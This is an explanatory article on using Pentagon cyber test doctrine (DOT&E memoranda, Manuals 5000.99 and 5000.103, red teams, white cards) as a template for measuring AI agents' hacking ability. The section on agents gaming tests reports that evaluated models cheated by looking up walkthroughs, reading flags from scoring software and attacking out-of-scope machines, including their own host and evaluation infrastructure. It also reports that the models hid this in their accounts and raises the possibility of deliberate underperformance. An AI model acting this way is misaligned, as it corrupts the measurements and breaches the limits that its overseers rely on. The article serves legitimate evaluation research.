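# US Defense Department cyber testing as a template for assessing AI intrusion capability

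## What are defense cyber testing and AI intrusion assessment?

In defense cyber testing, testers attack a military system through its networks and data connections, under controlled conditions, to learn whether the people who depend on it can still do their jobs. The US Department of Defense tests weapons, command networks and business software this way. AI intrusion assessment is a newer practice that judges the attacker rather than the target. Evaluators give an AI model hacking tools and a system to attack, then measure how far it gets.

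Defense cyber testing and AI intrusion assessment share much of their equipment and vocabulary, including simulated networks and staged break-ins, but defense testing is much older. The Pentagon's testers have had written procedures for this work since at least 2009. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers evaluations that began only in November 2023. That head start makes the Pentagon's practice a candidate template for AI evaluators.

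### Why weapons face cyber tests

Military testers have for decades tested new systems against mock missiles, artillery, aircraft and jamming. In August 2014 J. Michael Gilmore, then the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, which also refers to the director's office), told the heads of the military's test organisations to test systems against mock cyberattacks too. In the memorandum, *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (DOT&E, 2014), he argued that cyberattack had become as real a threat as the others, and that any exchange of data, "however brief", gives a skilled attacker an opening.

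The order covered every system under DOT&E's oversight that can send or receive digital information, even if the data travels on a USB stick. An aircraft may have no internet connection in flight, but technicians plug a maintenance laptop into it on the ground, and crews carry the mission plan aboard on a transfer device. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity OT&E*, a guidance note for test planners, gives both as examples of indirect connections that a test plan should map.

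Testers assess cyber survivability, which is how well a system and its users can prevent an attack, limit the damage from one that succeeds, and recover afterwards. They therefore emphasize the mission effect, meaning the loss or degradation of something the users need to do. Copying a maintenance log may have no mission effect if every sortie still leaves on time, while corrupting the targeting data may cause a total loss, even though the break-in was no harder. Gilmore also defined the system under test, meaning what a test is meant to judge, to include the operators and maintainers, their training and their tactics as well as the equipment. Sound software can therefore do poorly in a test if its crew is badly prepared.

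### Who does what

The program office buys the system. Its manager pays for the tests, makes sure contracts allow for them, and decides what to do about the weaknesses the tests find. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual issued under the Defense Department's newer name, sets out these duties.

The Defense Department does two kinds of testing. Developmental testers work alongside the engineers while the design can still change, looking for faults and checking performance against the specification. Operational testers later check whether ordinary users can do their work with the system in realistic conditions. An operational test agency, a military organisation separate from the program office, plans and runs the operational tests. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps each have one, and the Joint Interoperability Test Command does similar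 work across the services.

DOT&E oversees the agencies but does not usually run tests itself. For programs on its oversight list, the office approves the test plans, decides whether the testing was adequate, and uses the results to judge for itself whether the system is effective, suitable and survivable.

The attackers in an operational test are a red team, a group the department has authorised to act as the enemy. The National Security Agency certifies these teams and US Cyber Command accredits them. A red team is supposed to be threat-representative, meaning it matches the skills, tools and aims of the real attackers the system is likely to face. Intelligence agencies validate the description of those attackers, so the team does not choose which attackers to imitate.

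Network defenders also take part. Some work in the unit that uses the system, and others work for distant organisations that monitor the wider network. DOT&E wants both groups in the test if both would be on duty in real service. Without them, a test would overstate the danger from attacks that an alert administrator would have quickly stopped. Including them also lets DOT&E measure how long they take to notice an intrusion and react.

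### Why an authorisation to operate does not replace a test

Before a military system may run on a live network, an official has to sign an authorisation to operate. This comes at the end of a process called the Risk Management Framework, in which security staff choose controls from a standard catalogue (such as rules on accounts, passwords, logging and software updates), check that the system has them, and write down the risk that remains. The official then accepts or refuses that risk.

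Some programs have argued that they need no further testing once their authorisation is signed. Standard (2021), a briefing by a Defense Department test official, lists excuses that operational test agencies had heard from programs unwilling to test. One was that the program had already done enough under the framework, or already held its authorisation. Another was that a certification for commercial cloud services should cover the testing.

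The excuse is weak because the framework mostly checks whether protections exist. SERC's *Developmental Test and Evaluation and Cyberattack Resilient Systems* (2022), from a university-based research centre that works for the department, says that programs are usually not required to test their controls against a representative attacker, and that they have tended to leave out what defenders need to detect an attack and recover. A system can record every login, as the catalogue requires, and still fall to an intruder if nobody reads the records until the next morning. Weaknesses that look tolerable individually can also combine into a route to something vital, so the Department of War manual has testers examine what happens when an attacker exploits several together.

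Gilmore's 2014 memorandum made cyber testing a requirement independent of any certification or accreditation. The 2026 manual places authorisation between two rounds of testing. Components of the department must carry out developmental cyber tests before every authorisation decision and give the results to the official who decides. The system must then complete any authorisation it needs before the last readiness review for operational testing.

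Compliance work is still useful in operational testing. In the first stage, testers check a minimum list of controls that DOT&E drew from the same standard catalogue, including limits on user privileges, prompt software updates and working backups. They count the results as part of the evidence about a system's condition, then try to break in.

### The doctrine since 2014

Gilmore's memorandum replaced an older "six-step" process with two stages. In the cooperative assessment, testers search openly for weaknesses with the system owner's help. In the adversarial assessment, a red team attacks a unit using the system on a representative mission. Any overseen system with a two-way connection to an outside network had to go through both. For other systems, the operational test agency proposed a level of testing case by case, and DOT&E approved it.

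Operational tests come late, when repairs are expensive, so the department also wrote a guidebook that covers programs from their start. It was first published in July 2015 and revised in April 2018, and an amended edition followed as the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2020). The guidebook has six phases, which are unrelated to the six steps that Gilmore had discarded. The table summarizes the purpose of each phase as given in *Cybersecurity*, a set of slides by the Lockheed Martin engineer Olmstead (2018).

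| Phase | Kind of testing | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Understand the requirements | Developmental | Study what protection and resilience the system needs, and plan the testing |
| 2. Characterise the attack surface | Developmental | Find the routes an attacker could take, and plan how to measure harm to the mission |
| 3. Cooperative vulnerability identification | Developmental | Find weaknesses and tell the designers what to improve |
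| 4. Adversarial developmental test | Developmental | Attack with realistic techniques to see what risk is left |
| 5. Cooperative assessment | Operational | Describe the system's condition in its working setting, and scout for phase 6 |
| 6. Adversarial assessment | Operational | Show mission effects on a trained unit, and how well its defences work |

The last two phases are Gilmore's two stages, with their names unchanged. The guidebook added the four phases before them, which give engineers a chance to learn of a flaw while they can still redesign around it.

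In April 2018 DOT&E replaced the 2014 memorandum with another of the same title, *Procedures for Operational Test and Evaluation of Cybersecurity in Acquisition Programs* (2018). The new memorandum kept the two assessments and incorporated several rules that had been separate, including red team certification and a procedure for systems that handle money. It also adopted a definition of operational resilience from a department-wide instruction. Under that definition, information must be trustworthy, missions must be ready for that information to be degraded or lost (which assumes that some attacks will succeed), and the people running the network must have the means to prevail when something goes wrong.

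Both the memoranda and the guidebook had little authority. Standard's list of excuses includes the complaints that the DOT&E memorandum was only a recommendation, and only for programs under oversight, and that developmental cyber testing was backed only by a guidebook. The excuse about oversight had some basis in the 2014 memorandum, in which Gilmore gave orders for systems under oversight but only encouraged the agencies to do the same for the rest. The 2018 memorandum has a wider stated scope, covering all operational testing in the department.

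In December 2024, DOT&E issued Manual 5000.99, the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), and cancelled the April 2018 memorandum along with three others. The manual prescribes procedures that the heads of the services and agencies must follow for systems on every acquisition pathway. Cyberattack no longer has its own operational test policy and is now listed among the threats to survivability, alongside physical weapons, electromagnetic attack, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. The list also allows for threats based on artificial intelligence.

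In early 2025, DOT&E issued an interim Cyber Operational Test and Evaluation Guidebook to give cyber testers working instructions until joint guidance for developmental and operational testers was ready. That joint guidance has been slow to arrive. In a June 2023 webinar hosted by CSIAC, a Defense Department information centre on cybersecurity, the developmental and operational test offices presented plans that included a single manual on cyber testing (CSIAC, 2023). By July 2025, the work had narrowed to a manual for developmental testing alone, which had just passed its legal review (Standard, 2025). Standard also outlined a third version of the old guidebook.

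The developmental manual took effect on 25 February 2026 as Manual 5000.103. It replaces numbered phases with a repeating cycle of planning, preparing, executing, evaluating and reporting, and it encourages developmental and operational testers to share events and data. It does not merge their rules, and it states that developmental testing does not replace operational testing. Five months later, the Department of War's *Test and Evaluation of Cyberspace Effects and Enabling Capabilities* (2026), an instruction on the department's own offensive cyber tools, still directed testers to Manual 5000.99.

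As of early December 2026, no public joint document appears to have replaced the interim guidebook. DOT&E's *Guidance Archive*, an online list of older documents, includes the six-phase guidebook but not the interim one. This is only weak evidence that the interim guidebook is still current, because the newest dated policy on the list is from December 2024. It is safest to say that 5000.99 currently governs operational cyber testing, 5000.103 governs developmental cyber testing, and the interim guidebook supplies the operational detail.

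### What an AI intrusion assessment is

AI intrusion assessments test an AI agent, which is an AI model with tools and software that let it act over many steps towards a goal. A language model by itself only produces text, so evaluators wrap it in a program, called a scaffold, that gives it a goal and usually a command line on an attacking computer. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output and writes the next command. This repeats until the agent succeeds, gives up or runs out of budget.

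Evaluators can set that budget in steps, hours, money or tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The budget matters because an agent that finds nothing in an hour may find a way in after a day. The scaffold also affects results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier AI models, found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate on a benchmark of software engineering tasks by almost 40% over a minimal scaffold, though the gap later narrowed. A score therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, scaffold, tools and budget. Finding a combination that brings out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and AISI acknowledges that its results may generally understate what models can do.

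The simplest test is a single-skill challenge, usually in a format called capture the flag. Evaluators hide a short string of text, the flag, which an agent must find by exploiting one flaw, such as a badly built cipher or a web page that doesn't check what visitors type into it. A program can check whether the agent has produced the right string. AISI sorts its cyber tasks into four bands of difficulty, from novice up to work that typically requires at least ten years' experience, and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. AISI normally repeats every task ten times for each model because the same agent may solve a task on one try and fail it on the next.

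A cyber range is a simulated network built for attack and defense tests. An agent might start with control of one office computer and have to find out what else is on the network, steal a password, use it to move to another machine, and continue until it reaches a protected database. Nobody tells it which flaw to look for, and an early mistake can ruin the later steps. Evaluators can record how many stages the agent completed and whether it reached the end.

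Defense testers use a cyber range when attacking the live system would be unsafe or would disrupt operations. The range therefore has to represent a particular system, and the operational test agency must ensure that someone has validated how well it does so. AI evaluators more often use a range that resembles a plausible but fictional company.

Many assessments also include runs with safeguards disabled. AI companies train their models to refuse requests for help with hacking, and they add filters that block suspicious use. If these safeguards stay on, a low score may reflect refusals and reveal little about ability. The developer therefore gives the evaluators a version of the model that refuses less, or switches off the filters on their account. These runs measure what the model could do for someone who had bypassed its safeguards. This is a realistic scenario, because AISI has found ways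 around the safeguards of every system it has tested. The runs don't measure how much effort an attacker needs to bypass the safeguards, which requires a separate test.

Government bodies, AI laboratories and contractors all do this work. AISI, founded in 2023, studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, so it is outside the Pentagon's testing system. AI laboratories such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their own models before release. They also hire contractors such as Irregular, a security company that builds challenges and ranges and tests models on them. "Red team" has different meanings in AI and defense testing. AISI uses "expert red-teaming" for human specialists attacking a model, for instance by finding ways around its safeguards,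 whereas a Pentagon red team attacks a weapon or a network, and the test uses the team's skill to probe that target.

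## What changes when the attacker is the thing being tested?

The Pentagon can learn about a weapon from a cyber test because it already has some idea how good the attackers are. Testers hold the red team to a validated description of the enemy and treat the outcome as evidence about the weapon and its crew. AI evaluators instead keep the network fixed, send agents against it, and treat the outcome as evidence about the agents.

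The result of a cyber test depends on both the attacker and the target, whichever one is being assessed. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that AISI had run a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on two cyber ranges. The model completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. Someone who saw only the first result would think the model more capable than someone who saw only the second.

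### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Exam designers have a formula for separating the strength of a candidate from the hardness of a question, and it can be applied to attackers and networks. Let a be the attacker's ability and d the target's difficulty, which includes whatever the defenders contribute. Then:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − d)))

An attacker whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. A stronger attacker has a better chance, and a more alert night shift lowers it. Ability minus difficulty, a − d, equals the natural logarithm of the odds of success, ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability of success. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a paper on measuring AI systems, traces the approach to Georg Rasch's 1960 work.

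Suppose a human team succeeds in 25% of its runs against a network, and an AI agent succeeds in 75%. The team's odds are 1 to 3, so its a − d is about −1.1. The agent's odds are 3 to 1, so its a − d is about +1.1. Subtracting the team's value from the agent's removes d and leaves a difference in ability of about 2.2, which doesn't depend on how hard the network was.

Neither attacker has an absolute score, though. If the evaluator sets d at 0, the abilities are −1.1 and 1.1. If the evaluator sets d at 10, they are 8.9 and 11.1. Both sets of numbers fit the results equally well, because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), a paper on scales for AI ability, makes the general point that the choice of scale for a hidden quantity is arbitrary. An evaluator can report that the agent's ability is 2.2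 higher than this team's, but "a hacking ability of 2.2" can't be interpreted without a reference point.

The formula also predicts how both attackers would do on other networks, provided its assumptions hold:

| Network | Human team succeeds | Agent succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Easier by 2 | 71% | 96% |
| The original | 25% | 75% |
| Harder by 2 | 4% | 29% |

The agent leads by 50 percentage points on one network and by about 25 on each of the other two, although the gap in ability is 2.2 on all three. Comparing percentage-point leads across networks is therefore risky.

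The same arithmetic puts Cooling Tower about 1.25 above The Last Ones in difficulty for Mythos Preview. But with only ten attempts per range, an approximate 95% interval for that difference runs from −0.6 to 3.1, so these runs alone can't establish which range is harder. AISI had other evidence that Cooling Tower was harder, since no earlier model had completed it.

### Where one number fails

The formula assumes that attackers rank in the same order by success rate on every network. For example, a human team might succeed in 60% of runs on an undefended network, and an agent in 90%. If defenders then watch for unusual traffic, the team might work quietly and still succeed in 50% of runs, while the agent scans everything it can reach and drops to 20%. Giving each attacker a single ability score can't fit both results, because the agent is better at breaking in but worse at staying hidden.

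*Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability in AI evaluation, describes a version that can handle this. It replaces the single ability with several and weights them separately for each task, so stealth could count heavily on a defended network and barely at all on an undefended one. But each added ability is another quantity to estimate, and evaluators with only a few ranges don't have enough results to do that. For now, they would do better to report defended and undefended runs separately than to average them.

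Even when a single number fits, it may combine several factors. Measured ability reflects the scaffold and tools as well as the model, so *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), which fits the formula to AI agents, treats each combination of model, scaffold and tools as a separate agent. Measured difficulty can also reflect how strict the scoring is, whether the task is feasible, and how familiar the agents are with it.

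Repeated runs also work differently for people and agents. A human team that attacks the same network twice remembers where the passwords were. Evaluators can restart an agent with no memory of its last attempt, so ten runs are ten fresh tries by the same attacker. To get a human figure comparable to the 25%, they would need many teams of similar skill to attack once each, which costs far more.

### The network becomes the measuring instrument

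Defense testing uses a red team to measure a system's security, which is why the Pentagon certifies the team. Department of Defense Manual 5000.99 also requires planners to describe each threat they will portray and how it was validated. An AI assessment uses a network to measure the attacker's ability, so the network needs comparable scrutiny. Evaluators need to know that a legitimate solution exists, that there is no accidental shortcut, and that the defenders behave the same way in every run. Whether the network resembles a real company's is a separate question, because an unrealistic network can still rank agents consistently.

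These checks matter in practice. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) describes a cyber evaluation that AISI ran with an accidental misconfiguration that made it impossible to solve. If nobody had noticed, the model's failures would have looked like evidence of low ability.

Evaluators must then find out how difficult the network is. They can run many agents on many tasks and estimate the agents' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI security agents, does this with 250 tasks that every agent attempted four times. The fitted formula gives its three tiers of agents a 77%, 61% and 42% chance of solving the task of median difficulty. It also places 66 tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) above the strongest agent's ability, which means that agent should fail each of them more often than not.

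Every agent solved some of the *CWE-bench* tasks on every attempt, and no agent ever solved certain others. These tasks were too easy or too hard to show which agents were better. A range has the same problem once every new model completes it. A set of 250 short tasks can lose a few dozen this way and still be useful, but AISI had only two ranges in its May 2026 tests, so losing one would have removed half of them.

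Difficulty ratings can also come from judgment, as AISI's difficulty bands and time estimates do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* points to a cheaper method, having a language model read each task and rate its demands against a written rubric. Both methods rate a task before any agent has attempted it, which helps when a range is new. The ratings still need checking against agents' results, because a task that is slow for people may be quick for an agent, or the reverse.

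Manual 5000.99 requires defense testers to use the latest intelligence on threats and to evaluate systems again as those threats change, so a system that passed five years ago may face a stronger red team today. AI evaluators, by contrast, want to know whether this year's model is more capable than last year's, which is easier to judge on an unchanged network. But as descriptions of that network spread and end up in training data, it becomes easier for new agents even if their ability has not risen. When evaluators replace a network, they can keep results comparable by running some of the same agents on both the old and new ones.

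### What a failed attack shows

Failure is weak evidence in both settings because an attack is likely to fail whenever d is well above a, whether d is high or a is low. A red team may fail because it had too little time or lacked the right specialist, though the program office would like to conclude that d is high. An AI model may fail because the network was unusually hard or, as in AISI's misconfigured test, impossible, though the developer would like to conclude that a is low.

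Defense testers and AI evaluators also differ in how far they must generalise from their tests. Defense testers watch one team for a limited time, then judge how a system will fare against enemies who may study it for years. AI evaluators want to know what a model could do in anyone's hands, but they have tested it with only one scaffold and one budget, and a model that fails might succeed a week later with better elicitation.

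Repeating a test only helps rule out bad luck as the reason an attacker failed. If a red team attacks once and fails, its true success rate could still be as high as 95%, at 95% confidence. Ten failures in ten independent runs lower that upper limit to about 26%, which is still high for an attacker that can easily try again. The limit also applies only to that attacker, with that setup, on that network. If the scaffold is bad, a hundred more runs would mostly give a more precise estimate of how often the attacker succeeds with that scaffold.

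A record of the attempt is more useful than a result of "failed", because an agent that reached the last server and mistyped a command got much further than one that never found the login page. Manual 5000.99 asks cyber testers to report every attacker activity, successful or not, including the time, the tool, the level of access and the result. AI evaluators can easily keep a fuller record, because the scaffold can log every command.

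A success is usually stronger evidence than a failure. In a defense test, it shows that the system has at least one way in, which engineers can then close. In an AI test, it shows that the agent can compromise at least one network of that kind, provided the compromise was real.

### When the agent games the test

AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, and it published a detailed analysis of its cyber tasks. It defines cheating as any action that breaks the rules or goes outside the task's scope to reach the goal by a shortcut, whether or not the model meant to deceive. Every model tried to cheat in some runs, though none had been prompted to. They searched the internet for solutions, probed the evaluation software for the answer, and attacked machines other than the target, sometimes including the one they were running on.

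The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports how often five models tried to cheat, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. These are minimum figures, because AISI searched the transcripts with another language model, which can miss cases. AISI saw no clear trend with capability and suspects that the details of a model's training matter more.

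An attempt to cheat inflates a score only if it succeeds. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and it knows of no successful cheating in them. But when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old transcripts, it found that models had cheated successfully on coding and cyber benchmarks, in some cases by looking up walkthroughs of capture-the-flag challenges. AISI also says that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by the independent evaluation group METR.

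Suppose the agent in the earlier example won 75 of 100 runs, but in ten of those wins it read the flag from the scoring software. If the evaluator counts those ten as failures, the agent's success rate is 65% and its lead over the human team shrinks from 2.2 to 1.7. If the evaluator discards them, the rate is 72% and the lead is just over 2.0. Neither treatment is clearly right, because nobody knows how many of the ten runs the agent would have won legitimately. Evaluators should publish the number of such runs and say how they scored them.

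Real intruders don't respect the scope of a test, so an agent that breaks out of one may be showing exactly the skill that evaluators worry about. In AISI's misconfigured test, the model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. That deserves its own report, but it can't count as a success on the planned network. An agent that merely looks up a walkthrough has shown little about how it would do against a company for which no walkthrough exists.

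Defense testing has a milder version of this problem. When a radar is tested, only its crew can notice that a test is under way, and forewarned defenders may watch their screens more closely than usual. Under Manual 5000.99, planners describe how they will assess what the defenders knew before the attacks. Testers can begin by asking the defenders, but AISI found that asking models was unreliable. The models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

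An agent could also game a test by doing badly on purpose. A fictional company with a hidden flag offers plenty of clues that the network is not real, and an agent that recognised them could hold back. AISI's analysis covers attempts to score too high, so it does not estimate how often agents hold back. The possibility still weakens the case for treating an agent's failure as proof of low ability.

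### The Pentagon tests attackers too

The Pentagon also buys offensive cyber systems and has to test whether they work. If it does this well, those tests would be a more natural template for assessing AI intrusion capability than its tests of radars.

The largest public example is the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, US Cyber Command's plan for a connected set of tools for offensive and defensive operations. Its six main components include a data platform, a command system, a training environment and shared infrastructure for carrying out operations. *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)*, a chapter of DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), covers the architecture's testing during fiscal 2025.

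Nobody ran an operational test of the architecture as a whole that year. Some components had limited operational tests, mostly of cyber resilience, meaning how well the component itself withstands attack. DOT&E did not have enough data to make even a preliminary judgment of the architecture's effectiveness and suitability, or to evaluate whether its missions would survive a cyberattack. The military services continued to field new capabilities with insufficient testing because their test agencies could not keep up with frequent software releases.

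There was some progress. DOT&E approved a test strategy in the last quarter of fiscal 2025, although a year earlier it had expected to approve the first one in the first quarter. Cyber Command also made the Joint Interoperability Test Command the lead operational test agency. But DOT&E had to repeat recommendations from its two previous reports, including a regular schedule of operational tests. AI evaluators will not find a worked example here of how to measure an attacker.

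The written rules are more useful. Manual 5000.99 covers lethality, which is whether a weapon has the intended effect on its target, and includes cyber weapons. Testers use the weapon against a target that represents the class of enemy systems it is meant to defeat. They must assess how the enemy's awareness and defenses would reduce the effect, and what collateral damage the attack would cause. An AI intrusion assessment likewise tests the attacker against a stand-in target.

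Lethality testers also calculate how many weapons it takes to get the desired effect, and testers of AI agents can similarly calculate how many attempts a break-in takes. If attempts were independent, the human team in the earlier example would need 11 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, and the agent would need 3. Multiplying the number of attempts by the cost of each gives the cost of a likely break-in, which is easier to interpret than a difference of 2.2. On a defended network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, so both the team and the agent could need more attempts.

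The Department of War's July 2026 instruction on offensive cyber tools adds a standard evaluation framework so that one part of the department can accept another's results. It also directs testers to use the National Cyber Range Complex, a group of closed ranges, whenever reasonable. In an emergency, commanders may waive some, but not all, of the test considerations. The instruction is public, but an early predecessor, the Department of Defense's *Technical Assurance Standard (TAS) for Computer Network Attack (CNA) Capabilities* (2010), has been released with redactions.

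Testers of offensive cyber tools have already faced the problem of checking that a test target matches the real one. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon's weapon tester pushes for better assessments of offensive cyber tools* reports DOT&E's fiscal 2020 findings that testers needed artificial ranges to avoid damaging real systems, but lacked good access to intelligence on the targets and their defenses. An enemy could also, at any time, fix the flaw that a tool relied on. General Paul Nakasone, then head of Cyber Command, said in 2019 that its capabilities "rarely last six months".

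An AI agent differs from such a tool in two ways. A tool has a specification, and the July 2026 instruction is meant to give commanders measurable confidence that it "performs as designed". Nobody designs a general-purpose model to reach a particular depth in a particular kind of network, so AI evaluators have no specification to test against and must search for the limit of what the model can do. A tool also needs a human operator to choose the target, adapt when something goes wrong and decide what to do next, whereas an agent does those things itself. If the agent can find new flaws, it may remain dangerous after a patch that would have made the tool useless.

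The incentives may differ too. A program office usually wants its weapon to prove effective. An AI company may prefer a low score for dangerous capability, since a high one can bring delays or stricter safeguards. A test agency that looks for exaggerated claims of lethality would have to look for understated capability when it assesses a model.

On balance, lethality testing is the closer precedent for what AI evaluators are trying to measure. Survivability testing is a better guide to running the test because it has more developed public procedures for staging a long intrusion against live defenders. An evaluator could sensibly measure the attacker as a weapon tester would, using a red team's procedures to stage the attack.

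### The Pentagon's rules for testing AI

The Pentagon also has a manual for testing AI, but it does not apply to today's AI agents. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), Manual 5000.101, was written for military systems that contain AI or act autonomously. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, such as pictures of vehicles marked by type. It expressly excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. Today's agents rely on language models, which are generative, and developers commonly train them further with reinforcement learning.

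One Defense Department rule would still help AI evaluators. It requires a set of independent test data that shares no examples with the data used to build the system, and testers must withhold that set from the developers. The set should include unfamiliar cases and grow over time. The equivalent for intrusion assessment is a private range that no developer has seen. The manual also gives testers access to the training data, which would help an AI evaluator check whether a supposedly new challenge had already appeared there. Secrecy is harder with a commercial model, because an evaluator who reaches it through the developer's servers may expose the range to the developer.

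It is unclear whether anyone has explicitly proposed the Pentagon's cyber tests as a template for judging AI attackers. Manual 5000.101 and the think tank CNAS (2025) address the related question of whether the military's own AI works. CNAS recommends that the Defense Department adapt its test safety policies to AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It also cautions that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. The same caution applies to an agent's score on a simulated network.

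## Should AI evaluations copy the cooperative-then-adversarial sequence?

AI evaluators should copy the Pentagon's use of both cooperative and adversarial assessments, but they have less reason to copy the order. Testing an agent with and without help shows which parts of an intrusion it can't manage alone. The Pentagon runs the cooperative assessment first partly because a red team has far less time to prepare than a real enemy. That reason applies less to an AI agent, which is inexpensive to run and which evaluators can restart with no memory of what it learned.

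The interim guidebook of February 2025 covers both the cooperative and adversarial assessments. OPTEVFOR, the Navy's operational test agency, lists the guidebook among its governing documents in its *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025), which it revised in October 2025.

### The cooperative assessment

Testers begin with documents, such as network diagrams and reports of earlier tests. They interview administrators and operators, who may know about a shared password or a forgotten server that no diagram shows. Then they scan the system with automated tools and try to exploit the weaknesses they find, to see which ones let an attacker in.

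The network's defenders log what they see but don't respond, because blocking the testers early would keep them from finding weaknesses deeper in the network. Testers can then compare the defenders' logs with their own record to see which actions the sensors missed.

Appendix C of the guidebook sets the minimum data for testers to collect. They record the condition of the system's basic protections and describe each weakness. For each technique that gave them access or higher privileges, they note where they started and how much effort it took. They also report how many passwords they tried to crack and how many they cracked.

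DOT&E's 2018 guidance places the cooperative assessment well before the adversarial one, which gives the owner time to fix the faults.

The findings from the cooperative stage also make up for the red team's limited time. DOT&E said in 2014 that this stage could "substitute for reconnaissance activities" when necessary. This gives the attackers an advantage, but without it a system could pass only because the test was short.

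A cooperative assessment is sometimes enough. For a quick reaction assessment, OPTEVFOR suggests that testers consider a tailored cooperative assessment and report how well the system prevents attacks. This report does not show how well the system's crew would detect an attack or recover from one.

### The adversarial assessment

In the second stage, a threat-representative red team attacks a production-representative system, one that matches what will go into service. Trained users carry out a realistic mission, and the defenders can now respond.

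The red team works from three starting positions. An outsider has no legitimate access and must break in from elsewhere. A nearsider, such as a cleaner or a visiting contractor, can get physically close to the equipment but has no account on it. An insider has an account and misuses it. An outsider attack tests the outer defenses, while an insider attack skips most of them and tests how much damage one account can do.

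Appendix D specifies the minimum data to collect at this stage. Testers record the attackers' starting position, actions, targets and effort. They measure how long the defenders took to notice the attack and respond, and how long it took to restore what was lost. They also record any effects on the mission.

### White cards

A red team might spend nine days of a ten-day test failing to get through a firewall. If the test ended there, the program office would know that the firewall had held, but nothing about the network behind it. The test director can instead issue a white card, a simulated event or granted access that lets the test proceed. In this case, the card might be an account on an internal computer.

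White cards also replace attacks that would be dangerous to carry out. A red team that controls a ship's engine doesn't need to shut it down at sea. It can demonstrate that control, and the test director can tell the crew to act as though the engine had failed. The report has to separate what the attackers achieved themselves from what they were granted by white card.

AI evaluators could make good use of white cards. In an early test, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's Cooling Tower range, which focuses on the technology that runs industrial equipment. But AISI noted that the model got stuck in the office-computing sections, so the failure didn't necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems. Evaluators could have tested that directly by using a white card to place the model beyond those sections.

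### Help from the network's owner and from the model's developer

In a defense test, the program office is responsible for the system under test and supplies the documents about it. In an AI intrusion assessment, different parties have these roles, so "cooperative" can mean two things.

The network's owner, who is often the evaluator, can make the attack easier by providing a map, a password or a starting position inside the network. The model's developer can help evaluators see the model's full ability by providing a version without safeguards, advice on the scaffold and a large computing budget, but this doesn't weaken the network.

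The second, adversarial stage should remove the network owner's help but keep the AI developer's. Without the developer's help, evaluators couldn't tell whether an agent scored low because it refused, ran out of budget or failed to find a way in.

AISI has run tests with each kind of help. In one, it gave AI models access to its own staging environment, a copy of its live systems used for trying out changes. This was close to a real cooperative assessment because AISI owned the network and could fix what the models found. Every model found flaws worth patching, and a basic alerting system flagged nothing. For the Zero Energy range, by contrast, developers' safeguards were off but AISI had not planted a way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

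Some decisions depend on what an agent can do without the network owner's help. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, lists two ways a model can reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". An agent that succeeds when given a network map and a password hasn't met the second criterion.

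### One agent through both stages

Suppose evaluators build a simulated company network and ask an agent to steal a customer database. They disable the model's safeguards and allow 100 million tokens per run. In the first stage, the agent gets a network map, hints about weak points and an account on an office computer, while the defenders only keep logs. In the second stage, the agent gets the goal and an internet connection, and the defenders respond.

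If the evaluators ran only those two conditions, they wouldn't know which change had lowered the score, so they add two conditions in between and run the agent 20 times in each. In the formula from exam design, the log odds of success equal ability minus difficulty. All the numbers are invented.

| Condition | Successful runs | Success rate | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map, hints and an inside account; defenders only log | 18 of 20 | 90% | 2.20 |
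| Inside account only; defenders only log | 14 of 20 | 70% | 0.85 |
| Goal only; defenders only log | 10 of 20 | 50% | 0.00 |
| Goal only; defenders respond | 3 of 20 | 15% | −1.73 |

The agent's ability stays the same throughout, so the 3.93 drop in log odds comes from the increase in difficulty. Removing the map and hints lowers the log odds by 1.35, removing the account by 0.85, and adding active defenders by 1.73. These amounts depend on the order of the changes, because a map may matter more when defenders are watching for noisy scans.

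The runs are much better evidence for the combined effect of help and passive defenders than for the effect of each factor separately. The 95% interval is about 68% to 99% for the first condition and about 3% to 38% for the last, so the combined effect is clear. The intervals for the two middle conditions overlap heavily, and the evaluators would need many more runs to be sure that the inside account mattered at all.

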